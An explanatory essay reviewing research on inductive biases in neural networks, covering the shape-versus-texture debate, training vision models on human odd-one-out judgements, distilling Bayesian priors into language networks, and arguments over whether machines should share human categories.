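Young children who learn a new word for an object tend to apply it to other objects of the same shape, a preference psychologists call the shape bias. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reported that standard image networks rely more on texture. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another. When shown a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, assigned a probability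 of 63.9% to "Indian elephant". The next most probable labels were a lemur and a swan.

The usual score for such tests is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of pictures that the network classifies by their shape and N_texture the number it classifies by their texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks choose the texture in 70% to 80% of trials. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on photographs with altered textures, and it came to favour shape. They also reported better accuracy and robustness, which made shape bias a popular example of a human preference worth building into machines.

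Later researchers have disputed both the score and the conclusion. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network recognising 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one recognising 80% and 20%. Training can therefore raise the score by making a network worse at textures. The textures in the original pictures are also hard for people to identify. When participants named them, their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes.

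Kim and colleagues made clearer pictures that showed either a shape or a texture. On these, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. The balance is nearly even partly because they chose ten classes with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures. They also compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. The versions that used both cues more were more accurate on ordinary photographs, so favouring shape at the expense of texture may be the wrong goal.

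*Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background of the test pictures raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on altered textures did. A higher score after such training is therefore weak evidence that a network has become better at recognising shapes.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of using conflicting cues. They cut photographs into squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

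| | 9 shuffled pieces | 36 shuffled pieces | Smooth surfaces | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. However, their texture and shape tests are not quite comparable. By their own measures, smoothing the images left about half of the texture, while shuffling them in 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. It is safer to compare networks with people on the same test. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by about 2%, so the network depended on texture more than people do, even if texture was not its main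 cue. Modern training reduced this difference without any change in architecture.

The most useful cue also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it relied heavily on colour in most datasets. It relied on texture much more for satellite and aerial images than for everyday photographs. "Field" and "residential area" are human categories too, but they are hard to identify by outline. So the shape bias that helps children name objects may be the wrong one to build in, even when people set the labels.

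A built-in bias can also reduce accuracy when the cue it favours is missing. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes networks that shifted towards shape after learning from another model's outputs. When the researchers cut pictures into smaller and smaller pieces and shuffled them, these networks lost accuracy faster than the ordinary one. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) instead models the training on the development of human vision. It measures shape bias with the same disputed ratio, so its shape scores need the same caution.

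### Training on human similarity judgements

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), published in *Nature* in November 2025, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to transfer human similarity judgements as a whole instead of a single preference. Two of the researchers, Lampinen and Greff (2025), use pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* to show how models' judgements differ from people's. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

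Lampinen and Greff explain that training a powerful network directly on human choices, the obvious solution, makes it overfit and forget many of its earlier skills when the choices cover only a few thousand images. The THINGS collection has this limitation, even though it contains millions of choices.

Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore began with a teacher model. They took a strong vision network, left its weights unchanged, and fitted a simple transformation to its output:

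x′ = Wx + b

Here x is the network's list of numbers for an image, and W and b are adjustable weights. The researchers chose the weights to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices and how uncertain those choices were. The teacher then predicted 61.7% of human choices in the test data, close to the ceiling of about 67% set by disagreement among people.

Next, they used the teacher to judge millions of new triplets from ImageNet. Each triplet had two images from one of the teacher's clusters and one from another. Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to match the teacher's probabilities. For each triplet the student's penalty is

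Σ p × log₂(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each of the three possible answers and q is the student's. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.27 bits. It is zero only when the two sets match. A further penalty kept the student's weights close to their original values, so that it would retain what it already knew.

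To test the retrained networks, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. On comparisons between broadly different things, the original networks matched the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. The average person matched the majority of the other participants 62% of the time. Gains on fine distinctions within a category were smaller. The correlation between a network's uncertainty about a triplet and the time people took to judge it also rose, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5 on the broad comparisons.

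The retrained networks were usually better at other tasks too. Given one labelled example of each class, they classified new images more accurately than before in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection, and one network became 2.7 times as accurate on breeds of pets. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks often misclassify but people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

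These benefits are substantial, but most of the tests use categories that people chose, where a human-like bias should help. The tests do not show that the same training would improve predictions of, say, a pigment's reflectance. Some of the gain may also come from the teacher network's general ability, because the network was already strong before it was trained on the human judgements.

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that matching human judgements perfectly may not always be desirable, because those judgements contain flaws and contradictions and may vary between cultures. Their method also gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, whatever the context. Born and colleagues let similarity vary with context, which improved predictions of human choices even for networks already trained with Muttenthaler's method.

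### Why partial agreement may be worse than none

More agreement with people is not always better. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths (2023) compared vision networks and found that those agreeing very closely or very little with human similarity judgements learned well from few examples, while those in between did worse. Studdiford and colleagues cite this work to support the simpler claim that higher agreement improves learning from few examples, which omits the good results from networks with very low agreement.

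A simple calculation shows how partial agreement could be the worst case. Suppose a person and a learner each answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about which things are alike, and they agree on a randomly scattered fraction p of them. To correct the learner's answers, the person needs to send at least

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per question. If they agree on everything, no correction is necessary. If they disagree on everything, one instruction to reverse every answer is enough. At 90% or 10% agreement, the person needs to send 0.47 bits per question, and at 50% a full bit, because the learner's answers then reveal nothing about the person's.

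This probably does not fully explain the networks with low agreement. The worst network in Muttenthaler and colleagues' broad comparisons scored 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so its similarities were mostly unrelated to people's rather than reversed. Such a network might still learn quickly because it has useful features that people lack.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared existing networks, which differ in many other ways, so their result does not show that adding a little human alignment makes a network worse. The result is compatible with the gains Muttenthaler and colleagues reported, because their training brought networks close to the limit set by how much people agree with one another. But an engineer who can apply only a weak version of this training should not assume it will bring a proportionate share of the benefit.

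### Distilling a prior into a network

Another approach is to write down a preferred bias and transfer it to a network. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did this for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They wanted a network with a bias as strong as that of people, who learn grammatical patterns from far less data than ordinary networks need.

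They began with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. In one language, every string has an A, then one or more Cs, then either an F or a B. Each rule combines operations from a small set, such as "one or more copies of", and the prior gives higher probability to rules that use fewer operations.

Next, the researchers ran 25,000 rounds of meta-learning. In each round, they drew a language from the prior, trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. After enough rounds, the starting weights should suit any language that is probable under the prior.

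On 56 test languages, the resulting network learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for the task. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program. The resulting network took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

The network was also fast enough to learn from millions of words that parents had spoken to their children, a task far too large for the Bayesian program. In the preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) measured how well it predicted the next word by its perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty. With all the data, its perplexity was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary network. With a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the data, the figures were 51.2 and 57.4. The benefit depended on both the size of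 the network and the amount of data. The largest network gained more with half of the data (22.7 compared with 23.4) than with all of it, but large networks with very little data gained little. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a large network needs more English text to adapt a bias it learned from formal languages.

The network with the built-in bias also usually handled deeply nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", better than an ordinary network. The bias was designed for such sentences, and its rule "one or more copies of" resembles their nesting. When McCoy and Griffiths left these sentences out of one grammar test, the two networks scored almost the same (73.3% and 73.2%). The method worked less well for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

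In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the method gives the network good starting weights, not a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, but this network's training has no mechanism for doing that after the start. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the small training sets. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55, the network fitted its training strings better but often predicted new ones worse.

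They also tested whether the network had learned to count. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 As, the network reproduced the 25 most common strings perfectly, but it correctly predicted where a string ends only for strings with up to 38 As. The Bayesian program had learned the rule, which works for any length. The network's failure shows that it had not learned the intended rule, though this would hardly ever matter in ordinary use, because fewer than one string in four million has more than 38 As.

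Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) offer an explanation in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*. They found that this kind of training gives networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. Training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. A separate comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations do not show rapid learning of English.

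The starting weights are still an inductive bias, because they change how the network generalises from the same data. But the network did not acquire the bias the researchers wrote down. Anyone who tries to transfer human categories to a machine faces the same risk, because the machine can learn something else that gives the same answers on the usual tests. Unusual cases, like the very long strings, are the most likely to reveal the difference.

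### Arguments for sharing human categories

People can instruct a machine more easily if it groups things as they do. Suppose someone tells a gardening robot to trim the shrubs and leave the trees alone. The person cannot list every plant, so the robot has to decide which ones are shrubs and which are trees. If it groups plants by leaf chemistry, it might trim a young oak because it classes the oak as a shrub.

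Shared categories also help a machine generalize corrections as people intend. If a cleaning robot throws away a child's drawing and the robot's owner objects, a robot with the concept of a drawing will spare other drawings. A robot that groups things by material might start keeping every old receipt, or spare only drawings on the same kind of paper. Shared categories also make mistakes easier to anticipate, because the machine is likely to struggle with cases that people find hard, as Muttenthaler and colleagues' retrained networks tended to.

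Many human values also depend on human categories. Zack Davis, who writes about the philosophy of language, gives the example of poison. Cyanide and hemlock are both poisons because of what they do to human bodies, and a chemist with no interest in people would have little reason to group them. The chemical in chocolate that can kill a dog is harmless to people in normal amounts. A machine that classifies chemicals very well might therefore still need the human category of poison to follow the rule "do not poison anyone". "Cruelty" and "consent" are harder cases, because no laboratory test identifies them.

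Engineers cannot assume that a generally capable model will share human categories. Studdiford and colleagues compared language models' scores on standard benchmarks with how well their similarity judgements matched people's. Some benchmarks tracked this match better than others, but none fully accounted for it. Models trained to follow instructions matched people's judgements more closely than models without that training, while the number of parameters had limited influence.

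These arguments support giving a machine access to human categories, but they also allow it to have others. A system could predict reflectance with its own grouping of pigments and use ordinary colour words with customers, just as a chemist can say "salt" at dinner and "sodium chloride" at work. The difficulty is checking the translation between the two sets of categories. If they agree on everyday cases, people may stop checking and miss the rare cases where they differ.

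### Arguments against

A learner that categorizes things as people do may miss patterns that people have missed. Image networks gain accuracy from patterns that humans do not notice, and a chess model can play at grandmaster level even though human chess concepts are harder to detect in its later layers. These examples suggest that success does not always depend on human categories, though they do not show that such categories held a machine back.

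How much a human-like bias hinders discovery depends on how strictly engineers impose it. Suppose the prior makes a familiar grouping a million times as probable as an unfamiliar one that is actually correct. If each observation favours the correct grouping by two to one, 20 observations are enough to make it the more probable. Collecting them is easy where data are plentiful, but a serious burden where each one requires an expensive experiment. If the engineers exclude the unfamiliar grouping altogether, the learner cannot find it however much data it receives.

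Languages divide colour differently, so someone also has to decide whose categories the learner should use. Suppose 80% of the people who label a dataset speak a language that classes a certain shade of turquoise as blue, and 20% speak one that classes it as green. A learner that always labels that shade "blue" is right 80% of the time overall, but wrong every time for the second group.

For words, a machine can often avoid this choice by learning several vocabularies and using the one that fits the speaker. GPT-4 did this to some extent when it separated light and dark blue in Russian. The choice is harder to avoid with methods that change how similar a network's representations are to one another, because a single set of distances then has to serve everyone. A developer could fit a separate transformation for each group, but would need enough similarity judgements from each and would still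 have to decide which groups to recognise.

### Prediction or preference

Davis argues that categories should be judged by how well they predict, not by what people would like to be true. In his view, a category is a compact model that lets someone infer unseen properties from seen ones, so moving its boundary changes the predictions. He therefore considers it misleading to compare that boundary to a national border, which governments can redraw by agreement.

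One of his examples uses a number drawn at random from 1 to 8. Without further information, the best guess is 4.5, and the average squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even removes half the possibilities but only lowers the error to 5. Learning whether it is between 1 and 4 or between 5 and 8 also removes half, but lowers the error to 1.25. Both divisions convey one bit, but the second is much more useful to someone who needs to know roughly how large the number is.

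Davis accepts that values affect which properties are worth predicting, such as whether something is poisonous. But once someone has chosen those properties, the data determine which categories work best. He suspects that a person who still prefers a worse category usually wants to mislead others or themselves. For instance, a programmer who owns shares in an ore supplier might widen the category of valuable ore so that the factory pays the supplier more. Davis compares this to lying about a fixed percentage of the objects.

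One reader of Davis's argument objected that an openly announced definition deceives nobody, because listeners can allow for it. Davis replied that the same reasoning would excuse lies from a speaker whom everyone expects to lie at a known rate. Another reader thought the comparison with lying fails because listeners who are told that "book" now also covers vegan chocolate bars still have a fair idea of what to expect. They would have much less idea if the word covered random objects.

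A third objection was that a category can help people communicate even when it groups things that really differ. If a device could make everyone in a room vividly hallucinate a fire, people who care only about the experience might reasonably call it a fireplace, so that they could ask an architect for the cheapest kind. Davis agreed that the category could be good for that purpose, but said people should defend it by what they want from a fireplace, not by the manufacturer's feelings. His critic asked why people could not care about the manufacturer's feelings too. Davis's argument therefore relies on a clearer line between a legitimate purpose and a mere preference than there is.

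Which categories are best also depends on the measure used to score them. Squared error favors categories that help with guessing a number's size, but "odd or even" is more useful to someone who has to split a number of people into pairs. One reader added that most of the problem is choosing which features to measure, and proposed looking for categories that make their members' remaining details independent of one another, much as the natural abstraction hypothesis does.

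Davis's argument gives a useful test for proposals to build categories into machines, because applying it means stating what a category should predict. It is less helpful for categories that people create by agreement. In many countries, the category "adult" predicts whether someone can vote or sign a contract because people adopted a rule, not because anything in the body changes on an eighteenth birthday. A machine that predicts human behaviour well will learn what the age limit is, but its accuracy is not evidence about whether people should change it.
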